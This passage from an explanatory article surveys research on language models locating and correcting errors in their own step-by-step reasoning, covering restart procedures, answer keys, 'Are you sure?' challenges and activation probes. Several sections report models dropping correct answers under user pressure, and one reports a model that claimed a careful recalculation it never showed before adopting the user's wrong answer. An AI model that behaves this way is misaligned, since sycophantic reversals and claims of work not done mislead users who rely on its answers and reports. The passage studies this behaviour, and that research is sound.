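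Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step or reply that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged one step at a time. It got 39.8% right when it read the whole solution and gave a single reply, a format closer to asking a model for its weakest step. The other four models got between 10% and 30% right in the single-reply format.

Tyen and colleagues tested repair by having PaLM 2 return to the mistake in its own solution, write a different step there and continue. For comparison, they had it restart from a random step. The first two result columns below cover only solutions that contain a mistake, and the last two cover only solutions with a wrong answer.

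| Puzzle | Average steps | GPT-4 finds the mistake, whole solution | GPT-4 finds the mistake, step by step | PaLM 2 repairs the answer, true location | PaLM 2 repairs the answer, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 28% | 39% | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 59% | 63% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 39% | 67% | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 42% | 42% | 18% | 11% |
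| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 7% | 41% | 18% | 5% |

Giving the model the true location of its wrong step roughly doubled the number of answers it repaired in most of the puzzles. PaLM 2 still repaired fewer than half of its wrong answers when it was told exactly where to start again.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the bottleneck, but their scores don't separate locating a mistake from noticing that one exists, because a model also failed if it said a flawed solution had no mistake. PaLM 2 was the only model tested on its own solutions. When given whole solutions, it located between 0% and 6% of the mistakes, depending on the puzzle, but correctly recognized 84% to 100% of the solutions without mistakes. This suggests that it rarely judged any solution to be flawed, so its scores can't show whether it could have located a mistake if told there was one.

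Results since then are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models could not spot errors even when they could consult a correct reference solution, although the errors were in students' work, not the models' own. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to prefer flagging and correcting a wrong step over continuing from it. With a stronger model's explanations of the errors, this training raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by 1.0 to 5.4 percentage points across seven models. The relatively recent Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B gained only 1.0 and 1.3 points, perhaps because they already corrected themselves more often. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show how often the trained models flagged the right step.

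### Naming a step by its number

Samanta and colleagues removed the option that had confused the earlier scores. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The model writes one step and stops at the paragraph break. A program adds the step to the prompt and has the model write the next one, until it reaches an answer.
2. The program compares the answer with a key. If the answer is right, the procedure ends.
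3. If it is wrong, the model sees its own steps as a numbered list, along with the statement that the final answer is incorrect. It must name the first step that it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt forbids it to solve the problem again.
4. The program deletes the named step and everything after it. The model continues from there, and the answer goes back to stage 2, for up to ten rounds.

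In their worked example, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters is asked to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. Its first two steps correctly find a vector that connects the lines. Step 3 uses a faulty method, projecting this vector onto any line at right angles to the other two. In three dimensions there are many such lines, and they give different lengths. Step 4 picks one of them and gets a wrong answer. When told the answer is wrong, the model identifies step 4 as the error. It restarts there, picks another line and gets another wrong answer, because it still uses the method from step 3. On the second try it identifies step 3 as the error, switches to the correct formula and gets the correct answer, 7.

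The eight models came from three families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) and had from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The two GPT-OSS models normally reason privately before they answer, but Samanta and colleagues had them skip this so that all the reasoning was visible. Three of the six benchmarks were competition mathematics, and the others were multiple-choice tests of word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. Each benchmark supplied 100 problems, except one mathematics competition, which supplied 40.

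A restart has a clean prefix if none of the steps it keeps contains an error. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the named steps left a clean prefix. When the models instead saw their solutions as running text and had to quote the passage where the error began, 17% to 67% of their replies left a clean prefix. Samanta and colleagues conclude that dividing the reasoning into separate steps lets models locate their errors more reliably.

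Most of the difference, however, comes from failed quotations. In 26.9% of cases, the program received no quotation or could not find the quoted words in the solution. Only 0.8% of the numbered replies failed. The first two result columns below cover only solutions for which the model gave a usable location both by quotation and by number.

| Model | Named a step after the first error, by number | The same, by quotation | No usable location, by number | The same, by quotation |
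|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 49% | 39% | 0% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38% | 40% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 33% | 29% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 66% | 62% | 5% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 30% | 45% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 31% | 39% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 16% | 17% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 8% | 15% | 0% | 21% |

Across all models, 65.5% of the replies that gave a step number left a clean prefix, meaning that no error came before the named step, compared with 47.5% of the replies that quoted the step. Among replies that gave a usable location, the figures were about 66% and 65%. Models with at least 14 billion parameters did do better with numbers, naming a step after the first error in 25% of cases, compared with 30% when they quoted the step. This difference is much smaller than the headline ranges suggest.

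Both versions also started from the same text, with or without step numbers. The comparison therefore tests two ways of identifying a step, not whether writing one step at a time makes errors easier to find. Asking a model to number its steps is still worthwhile because a number identifies a step unambiguously. But a person can usually recognise a slightly misquoted passage when a program can't, so numbering helps a user less than it helped these restarts.

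### What a clean prefix measures

A model that always blamed step 1 would always leave a prefix with no errors, because nothing comes before step 1, but it would give a reader no information about where the error is. In the paint problem, the error is the subtraction in step 2. Naming the coverage assumption in step 1 would still count as a success, and restarting from there might well fix the subtraction by accident. Naming step 3 would count as a failure, even though a caretaker who looked at 2 × 116 might ask where the 116 came from.

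Choosing a step at random does fairly well on this measure. In a ten-step solution with its first error in step 4, a random choice leaves a clean prefix 40% of the time but picks step 4 itself only 10% of the time. The lowest rate in the experiment, 36%, is therefore no evidence that the model located its error better than chance.

Exact matches are a better test for the weakest-step question, and the larger models show some ability on it. Samanta and colleagues plotted how far each named step was from the reference location. For larger models, the differences cluster around zero, and a high percentage of their clean prefixes come from exact matches. Smaller models' replies are more spread out and tend to fall too late. The amount of text the models kept is also evidence against blind early guesses. Restarting from step 1 every time would have saved no writing, whereas the models' restarts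 saved 30% on average.

The reference location of the first error is uncertain. Samanta and colleagues had three Anthropic models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each pick out the first error. They used the step that at least two models named, or the middle one if all three differed. All three agreed on 68% of the solutions, and their choices were within two steps of each other on 86%. They were further apart on the other 14%, even though the typical solution had only five to ten steps. Models from one company may also miss the same errors, so even a unanimous choice could be wrong. Percentages scored against this reference are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how often a model finds its true error, and Samanta and colleagues present them that way. Human labels would not remove the problem entirely, since experts also disagree about where an argument first fails.

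The reference does predict which restarts work. A restart from a clean prefix reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as one that kept an error. The obvious explanation is that a kept error carries over into the new attempt, as it did in the problem with the parallel lines. But clean prefixes also tend to be shorter, which leaves more of the solution open to change, and they may be more common on easier problems, where any new attempt is more likely to succeed. Tyen and colleagues controlled for difficulty by restarting the same solutions from the true error location and from random ones. Restarting from the true location still worked better, by a factor of about two in most puzzles.

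For the same reason, the gains in final accuracy are weak evidence about localization. With the answer key, the full procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 32% to 59% on problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 50% when it located errors by quotation. Llama 3 8B rose from 21% to 67% on the graduate-level science questions. But those questions are multiple choice, and a model that can retry until its answer matches the key will get many of them right whichever step it names. A comparison run with random restarts and the same number of attempts would show how much of the gain comes from the named steps.

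### Learning from errors the model located itself

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* includes such a comparison, although the restarts happen during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes several attempts at a problem and receives a reward for each right answer. The standard method, GRPO, gives every word in an attempt the same share of the credit or blame, so even the correct steps in a failed attempt are blamed. Restarts make credit assignment more precise because if four attempts have the same beginning and only one succeeds, the difference must lie in what came after.

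Samanta's team compared two ways to choose where to restart a failed attempt. One picks a step at random. The other, called SRPO, tells the model that its answer is wrong and asks it to name the first wrong step, using almost the same prompt as in the earlier experiment. In both cases, the model writes four new endings from that point, and training applies only to the new text.

A mathematical analysis shows why choosing a good place to restart should matter. Let p be the share of points in the model's attempts where some other next step would be better by at least a fixed margin. With random restarts, the number of samples needed for a reliable update grows in proportion to 1/p². With a perfect guide to those points, the number of samples doesn't depend on p, and the guaranteed improvement from each update is larger by a factor of about 1/p. If one point in ten is worth revisiting, a perfect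 guide needs 99% fewer samples per update. These guarantees apply to a simplified algorithm with a perfect guide, and a model is far from perfect at identifying its own errors.

SRPO's advantage over random restarts was clear in programming and uneven elsewhere. On 383 programming problems, SRPO reached the same success rate two to three times as fast as both random restarts and the standard method, and its final success rate was higher. For general reasoning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten with Qwen and six with OLMo, but random restarts did slightly better on new olympiad problems with both models. The largest gains were OLMo's in physics (54.5% with SRPO against 33.9% with random restarts) and materials science (55.9% against 37.9%). The size of these gains is uncertain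 because the random-restart scores had standard deviations of 12 and 19 points over three training runs.

The researchers also compared the steps OLMo named on the programming problems with those Claude Opus 4.5 chose. The solutions averaged about 17 steps. About half of the steps OLMo named left a clean prefix, and the rest came too late. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of the restarts from a clean prefix and 16.3% of the other restarts.

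So a model can be wrong about the location half the time and still choose better restart points than chance. However, part of the benefit may come from position alone. OLMo mostly named steps in the early-middle part of the solution, while the random restarts were spread evenly. An earlier restart is more likely to remove the error, even if the model cannot identify the wrong step. Random restarts drawn from the same range of positions would have tested this.

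### Errors near the start

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give further evidence in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that early errors do the most damage. They studied two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on problems from a hard mathematics competition. They cut each chain of thought wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, so their "first step" is usually a whole first attempt. In a test set they built later, the first step averaged 1,355 tokens, roughly a thousand words.

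They first had the models answer from this opening alone. When that early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full chain was 40% lower than when the early answer was right, and the two results had a correlation of 0.60. This could partly reflect problem difficulty, since models tend to do worse on both the opening and the final answer when a problem is hard. But the drop was also large among problems of similar difficulty, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest.

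To test cause and effect, they then altered the opening. They took the model's correct summary of a solution, deleted the sentences that revealed the answer and used the rest to start a new chain. In a second version, they also changed the correct value by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively", a cue to reconsider. The false value cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B.

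The drop shows that these models often failed to recover from a bad opening. But the altered text was almost a finished solution with a false result, which is a stronger influence than an ordinary early mistake. Liao and colleagues also didn't plant the same false value later in the chain, so this test can't show that the beginning matters more than the middle. Their evidence for that is indirect. The text of the opening was the most similar to the final conclusion, and the similarity declined with each later section. But a complete first attempt would resemble the conclusion even if it had no influence on it.

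Larger models may recover better. Liao and colleagues collected 53 problems, each with a flawed opening that two smaller models had failed to overcome, and gave them to eight open reasoning models. Most of the models scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started fresh, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower.

In the solutions that Samanta and colleagues examined, first errors were concentrated in the first half, and the smaller models tended to name a step that came too late. If the named step looks sound, it makes sense to check the earlier steps before the later ones, especially the step that chose the method. In the example with the parallel lines, the model named the calculation in step 4, but the error was in the method chosen in step 3. Bogdan and colleagues also found that planning sentences influence the answer more than calculations do, which is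 another reason to check the choice of method.

### What the answer key supplies

Telling a model that its answer is wrong draws attention to an error and also selects which solutions to question. In Tyen and colleagues' results for the puzzle about swapped objects, restarting corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8% because it has many more right answers to spoil. The more reliable the model, the more its user needs to know which answers are wrong before acting on a step it names.

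The answer key also lets the model try again. Qwen first picked a step that wasn't the error, and it found the actual error only after its new answer was also marked wrong. A user who asks once about the weakest step gets the equivalent of that first reply, with no sign that it is mistaken. When Samanta and colleagues had the models judge their own answers without the key, the average gain from the same procedure fell to between 3 and 6 percentage points.

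Some users do know that the answer is wrong. A programmer whose code fails a test knows that something is wrong, as does a bookkeeper whose total doesn't match the bank statement. The caretaker will know too, once the walls are finished and the sixth tin is still unopened. In these cases it is better to tell the model that the answer is wrong, explain how, and ask for the first step it can't justify. Someone who only suspects an error shouldn't present it as a fact, because a model told to give exactly one step number will give one whether or not there is an error.

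## What happens when the question is asked about sound reasoning?

A model can answer "Which step are you least sure of?" about any chain of reasoning, because some step always ranks last. If the model in the paint problem had subtracted correctly and got 5 tins, it would still name a step, probably with a sensible reason. The caretaker could not tell this reply from one about a flawed solution.

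"Which step is wrong?" is a riskier question because it assumes there is an error. Models can be quick to accept such an assumption, as *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found with Minerva-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts contained false statements in different wordings and always invited the model to correct them. When a prompt assumed the falsehood while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it in 18 of 25 cases. When a leading question asked about the falsehood directly, the model went along with it in only 1 of 25. This was a small model and the falsehoods were about facts, but "Which step is wrong?" similarly asks where the error is while assuming that there is one.

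### How often the named step is wrong

Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions contain an error, and that the model names the right step in 60% of those. Out of 100 solutions, 20 are flawed, and the model names the wrong step in 12 of them. In the other 8 it names a sound step. The remaining 80 solutions have no wrong step to name. So only 12 of the 100 named steps are wrong:

share of named steps that are wrong = share of solutions with an error × share of errors located = 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

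The share of answers that identify a real error can fall as models get better. A model that makes an error in 5% of its solutions and locates 80% of those errors would identify a real error in only 4 of every 100 solutions.

The question is still useful to a reader who checks the named step. One check per solution catches 12 of the 20 errors, while checking a random step in ten-step solutions would catch about 2. If the named step is right, the chance that the solution contains an error drops from 20% to 9%, since 8 of the 88 such solutions are flawed. The question causes problems when the reader takes the reply as evidence of an error or tells the model to fix the named step. The result then depends mainly on what the model does with steps that were already right.

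### Doubting a step that was right

Theron measured this in a second experiment with the four models whose step ratings had failed to flag their errors. Theron cut off solutions containing errors just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's rating for that step with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each version. For comparison, Theron did the same after sound steps at similar points in error-free solutions. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

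| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a wrong step rated 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After a wrong step rated 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Gain from doubt, in points | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| After a sound step rated 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| After a sound step rated 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
| Harm from doubt, in points | 3.5 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
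| Break-even share of wrong steps | 36% | 56% | 67% | 45% |

A low rating helped every model recover from an error but also led each one to abandon some sound reasoning. Another version of the prompt included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track rating was below 50%. This increased both Phi-4's gain, to 35.0 points, and Llama's harm, to 22.8 points.

Theron also measured how often the models rechecked their work, as indicated by words such as "wait" and "mistake". Under the instruction to re-examine, Llama did this in 92.3% of continuations after a doubted wrong step and in 91.7% after a doubted sound one. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases. The low rating led these models to look for an error about as often when the step was sound as when it was wrong.

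The last row of the table shows how often the doubted step has to be wrong for the doubt to pay off. If p is the share of doubted steps that are wrong, then

expected change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × harm

This is zero when

p = harm / (gain + harm)

For Llama, the break-even share is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. With the instruction to re-examine, the break-even shares ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral. The Phi-4 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 18 sound solutions.

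In the example above, only 12% of the named steps were wrong, which is below all of these thresholds. If Llama's gain and harm applied to those 100 solutions, doubting the named steps would correct about 1 wrong answer and make about 10 right answers wrong. The harm would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Theron used only problems that the model sometimes got wrong. A model is less likely to change an answer that it gets right every time.

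An inserted rating also differs from a user's question because it appears in the middle of the solution, as if the model had written it, and affects all the steps that follow. A user asks about a finished answer, so the model can name a step without changing anything. The harm becomes relevant if the user's next message is "Then fix it." Theron also tested a version closer to a user's remark by adding the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the number of the step that was actually wrong. This corrected between 13.3% and 43.0% of the solutions, and in every model it corrected more than the low rating alone did. Theron did not try the sentence after sound steps, so how much harm it would do there is unknown.

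Asking about every step in turn would further raise the risk of a false alarm. Theron gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. Over five sound steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

### "Are you sure?"

People more often express doubt by asking "Are you sure?" The question contains no evidence, but it can still hint that something is wrong. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains that a user who agreed with the answer would be unlikely to ask again. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average after being asked this question.

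Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tried it on four later models with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. In a separate test, they replied "You are wrong!" to the same first answers.

| | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
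| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but far fewer when told it was wrong. Claude did the opposite. Gemini kept most of its right answers either way. A user therefore can't assume that the gentler wording is safer, or that a model that withstands one challenge will withstand another. Saadat and Nemzer didn't run a control in which the models answered again without a challenge, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts.

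Huang and Zhang (2026) added such a control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed the same conversations with and without the user's challenge on eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On short moral questions, "Are you sure?" raised the rate of changed answers by an average of only 2 to 3 percentage points over the control, while an opposing opinion from the user raised it by 12 to 13 points. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer just twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" Huang and Zhang did not treat the questions' consensus labels as the truth, so the results measure the models' stability, not their accuracy.

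Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic puzzles, which make it possible to tell whether a model is correcting its answer or giving in to the user. The model tracks two numbers through dozens of rounds and reports whether the first ends up above or below a threshold. In one puzzle, the first number ended at 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 miscalculated the number as 93 but still correctly replied "smaller". After the user said they were fairly confident in "larger", the model announced a careful recalculation, showed none of it, and reported 94 and "larger".

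Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to redo the work. Under most of the polite challenges, between 70% and 91% of its replies contained new calculations, up from 15% without a challenge. When it did recalculate, its final answer was correct at least 84% of the time. So if a model changes its answer when challenged, the change deserves little trust unless the reply contains new working.

Their closest test to the weakest-step question gave Sonnet 4.6 a complete round-by-round derivation as its own earlier answer. Some derivations were correct, and others had an error in one round that carried through to the end. When asked "Are you sure?", the model corrected 38% of the flawed derivations and abandoned 4% of the correct ones. This ratio is much better than the one Theron found, with a more capable model that could see its whole solution. By the break-even formula, the question improves accuracy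 if more than about 10% of derivations are flawed. In a sample of replies to flawed derivations, the model pointed to the corrupted round or gave its true value 39% of the time, and all of those replies corrected the answer. Haiku 4.5 never did this in its sampled replies. The test covered only about 20 variants of one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that a capable model can respond differently to sound and flawed steps.

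Suggesting a particular answer is riskier than only expressing doubt. Gupta and colleagues tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using challenges that did and did not name an alternative answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. If the caretaker wants to know whether 5 tins would be enough, asking "Shouldn't it be 5?" is a poor test, because a model might well agree to 4 just as readily.

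A model that never changes its answer would be no better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer without new evidence and correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. As the title indicates, training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second. The caretaker's best challenge is therefore specific: "120 − 14 is 106. Does that change your answer?"

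### Faults that aren't there

Asking a model to criticize work can lead it to invent a fault. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example in which one model reviewed another's correct answer, 17, to a geometry problem about counting circles. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a well-known result in geometry, to argue that the number had to be smaller, and the first model changed its answer to 7. The example shows that an invented fault can sound as expert as a real one, but it was chosen for its clarity and doesn't indicate how often this happens.

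The best figures come from computer code, where tests can show whether a program works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often rejected correct programs and that more detailed prompts could make this worse. But measuring the size of this effect requires knowing which programs are correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Sabry (2026) repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen in which asking for an explanation and a fix had led models to reject many more correct programs. Sabry found that the released checking code had never run the tests for one of the benchmarks.

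With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also explained and fixed the fault. In a set of 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, asking for the explanation and fix would add about 2 false alarms and produce about 9 working repairs. Asking for a reason therefore does little harm here, although some of the "fixes" to correct programs broke them.

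False alarms can also vary greatly between models. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models looked for defects in 15 correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 flagged 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a third, and o3-mini flagged none. With so few queries, the differences could be due to chance.

Asking for a fixed number of faults, such as the three weakest steps, has the same drawback as asking for one, because a model can always fill the list. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which had models name three specific flaws in their answers, notes that they could comply by naming three points of style. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tests the problem more directly, with prompts that ask whether a text has errors, assert that it does, or give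 a number of errors that is too high or too low by two. As its title says, such framing distorts the counts.

### Allowing for the answer "nothing is wrong"

One remedy is to ask the model first whether the answer is correct, and ask for a step only if it says no. Samanta and colleagues did this when they removed the answer key from their procedure for locating and rewriting wrong steps. Over all rounds, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. The full procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

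The procedure raises accuracy only if enough of the original answers are wrong. If 20 of 100 are wrong, it corrects about 2 and spoils about 3 correct ones. It breaks even when about 27% are wrong (3.9 / (10.8 + 3.9)). The 10.8% and 3.9% rates are averages over eight models on six sets of problems, and the more capable models did better.

The models also accepted a smaller share of right answers in later rounds. This may be partly a selection effect, because a right answer leaves the procedure as soon as the model accepts it, and those that remain are more often ones the model tends to reject. Either way, a user who keeps asking for another check gives the model more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

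The first check is the closest to what a user would do, and Samanta and colleagues ran it in two ways. In one, the model judged its solution with the solution in view. In the other, it wrote up to five questions about facts and calculations in the solution, answered each without seeing the solution, and then compared the results with the solution. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model flagged and the share of right answers it accepted.

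| | Solution in view: wrong flagged | Solution in view: right accepted | Separate questions: wrong flagged | Separate questions: right accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 77% | 43% | 54% | 76% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59% | 77% | 76% | 68% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 42% | 91% | 43% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15% | 95% | 35% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 21% | 97% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 43% | 95% | 46% | 92% |
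| GPT-OSS, 20B | 85% | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 88% | 92% | 85% | 96% |
| All models | 55% | 89% | 59% | 89% |

If the model is a good judge, asking it first whether a solution is flawed makes the weakest-step question much more informative. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are flawed. With the solution in view, GPT-OSS 120B would flag about 18 of them, along with 6 sound ones. If it then named the faulty step in 60% of the flawed solutions, 44% of the steps it named would contain errors, compared with 12% when it has to name a step in every solution. However, it would miss two or three flawed solutions. The smallest Llama model would flag 61 solutions, only 15 of them flawed, so its verdict would help much less.

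Another option is to let the model reply that no step is wrong. Samanta and colleagues' prompt let the model reply 0 if it found no error, but only when it didn't have the answer key. With the key, it had to give exactly one step number. They didn't compare the two prompts on the same solutions, so the effect of this option is unknown. A model can also choose "no error" too readily. PaLM 2 had the same option in Tyen and colleagues' tests and seldom judged any solution to be flawed. A user could ask which step the model is least sure of and, separately, whether it thinks that step is wrong.

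Naming the kind of error to look for may help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared several prompts for models that judged other models' reasoning. The judges caught more than 75% of contradictions and invented facts with every prompt, but the study concludes that what a judge catches depends partly on whether the user already suspects that type of error. The prompt "Check every subtraction" would suit the paint problem, but the caretaker would need a reason to suspect the subtraction.

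### Asking how the answer could be wrong

A user can also ask what would show a step to be wrong. This leaves open whether the step is wrong, and a good reply gives the reader something to check, such as "Step 2 is wrong if 120 − 14 is not 116." The reader can then do the subtraction instead of relying on the model's opinion.

Psychologists have long used questions like this with people. Hills describes several forms, such as asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe or to list reasons against their first judgment. In another form, the pre-mortem, people imagine that a decision turned out to be wrong and explain why. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, participants answered factual questions, considered how they might be mistaken, and then answered again. According to Hills, combining the two answers helped about ten times as much as just having people answer twice.

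In that result, the participants' second answers were useful as another opinion to combine with their first. A chatbot's revised answer usually replaces the original, but a user could keep both and look for the step where they differ.

Hills proposes asking models "Could you be wrong?", but supports the question only with demonstrations. In one, ChatGPT-4o was told to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. It assigned family words such as "home" and "wedding" to Sara, and work words such as "salary" and "office" to John. When asked the question, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another demonstration, it answered a medical question about a made-up disease and, when asked if it could be wrong, replied that the disease appeared to be fictional. Both replies began by admitting that it could be wrong. Because a model could truthfully say this about any answer, the admission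 is little evidence of an error. The specific reason that follows is the useful part. Hills did not try the question on sound answers, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

Asking for counterarguments is also risky because a capable model can argue for almost anything. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a right answer after seeing its own argument for a wrong one. The model first writes an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, it answers the question, sees that argument and answers again. A user who asks what is wrong with a step and then asks for a final answer in the same conversation may unintentionally create the same situation.

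Separate questions avoid some of this pressure, because the model answers them without seeing the solution or an argument against it. Across all models, they raised the average share of wrong answers flagged from 55% to 59% and didn't change the share of right answers accepted. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 14B flagged more than twice as many wrong answers but accepted fewer right ones, while both GPT-OSS models flagged slightly fewer wrong answers and accepted more right ones.

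In the paint problem, the caretaker could open a new conversation and ask, "A hall has 120 m² of wall, and doors and windows take up 14 m². How much is left?" In the invented figures from earlier, the model gets this subtraction right in 99 of 100 fresh attempts, so it would almost certainly answer 106, which would expose the error in step 2. If the original work were correct, the answer would almost certainly confirm it. Separate questions therefore work well for catching rare slips, but less well for a mistake the model makes every time, such as misunderstanding how paint coverage works, because the separate answer is likely to repeat it. Five questions can cover all five steps of the paint problem, but for a solution of 144 sentences, someone still has to choose which steps to ask about.

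## When a weak step goes unnamed, has the model missed it or kept quiet?

Suppose the caretaker asks for the weakest step, and the model names the coverage assumption in step 1 instead of the faulty subtraction in step 2. The model may have missed the error because nothing in its processing distinguished step 2 from a sound step. It may have an internal signal of the error that never affects what it writes. Or it may be able to report the error but not do so, for example because its training rewarded answers that looked correct. A better question can get the model to report the error in the third case, but not in the first.

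The reply alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The flat ratings that Theron found aren't enough either, because the model writes those too, and they may track its willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. The table shows which evidence would distinguish the three explanations.

| Explanation | Can a detector trained on activations find the error? | What would get the model to name it? |
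|---|---|---|
| The model has no sign of the error | No | New evidence, such as a fresh calculation |
| It has a signal that doesn't reach its words | Yes | Training that connects the signal to its words |
| It could report the error and doesn't | Yes | A different question, or a reward for admitting errors |

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A detector may learn from its training examples to find errors that the model itself doesn't detect. A new prompt may change the reply only because it contains a hint, such as "your answer is wrong". Training may teach a model to find errors it couldn't find before, rather than report ones it already recognized. Any test also has to include sound solutions, to count false alarms.

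### Error signals in a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads some of these numbers and predicts something about the text, such as whether the latest step is correct. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on Llama models in four stages:

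1. They took correct worked solutions to primary-school maths problems and had GPT-4o write wrong versions of individual steps, with errors in calculation, logic or common sense.
2. They gave the Llama model the problem, the earlier steps and either the right or the wrong version of the next step.
3. They recorded the activations at the last token of that step from every attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier in the text.
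4. For each head, they trained a probe on 8,000 examples to tell right steps from wrong ones, and tested it on another 1,000.

The best probes classified up to 85% of the steps correctly, though luck probably raised this figure a little because it is the top score among many heads. A bigger problem is that the errors were written by GPT-4o, with the correct solution in view, and not by the Llama models themselves. A model may react to "120 − 14 = 116" in a text it is given but not when it has just written the 116 itself, because whatever led it to write the wrong number may also make the number look right.

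Chen and colleagues then combined the best heads into a single predictor and compared it with the stated confidence of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The test used complete answers rather than individual steps. On one set of factual questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.934, against 0.640 for stated confidence. On science questions, the figures were 0.937 and 0.784, but the average probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better, at 0.949. On those questions, anyone with access to token probabilities could have obtained this signal without training a probe.

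The predictor was also used to choose between candidate steps while Llama 2 was writing. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, depending on the model's size. A predictor that could recognize 85% of the model's own errors might have produced a larger gain. The candidates may often have shared the same mistake, or the signal may be weaker for errors the model makes itself.

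*Reasoning with Confidence* (2025) addresses this gap by testing a detector on steps the model wrote. The detector, called an uncertainty head, is a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters. Its inputs are the attention weights and token scores of Qwen3-8B, which stays unchanged. The researchers trained the detector on 32,000 maths solutions and used it to rank steps from most to least suspicious. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are wrong. If 6% of steps are wrong, a random ranking scores about 0.06 and a perfect one scores 1.

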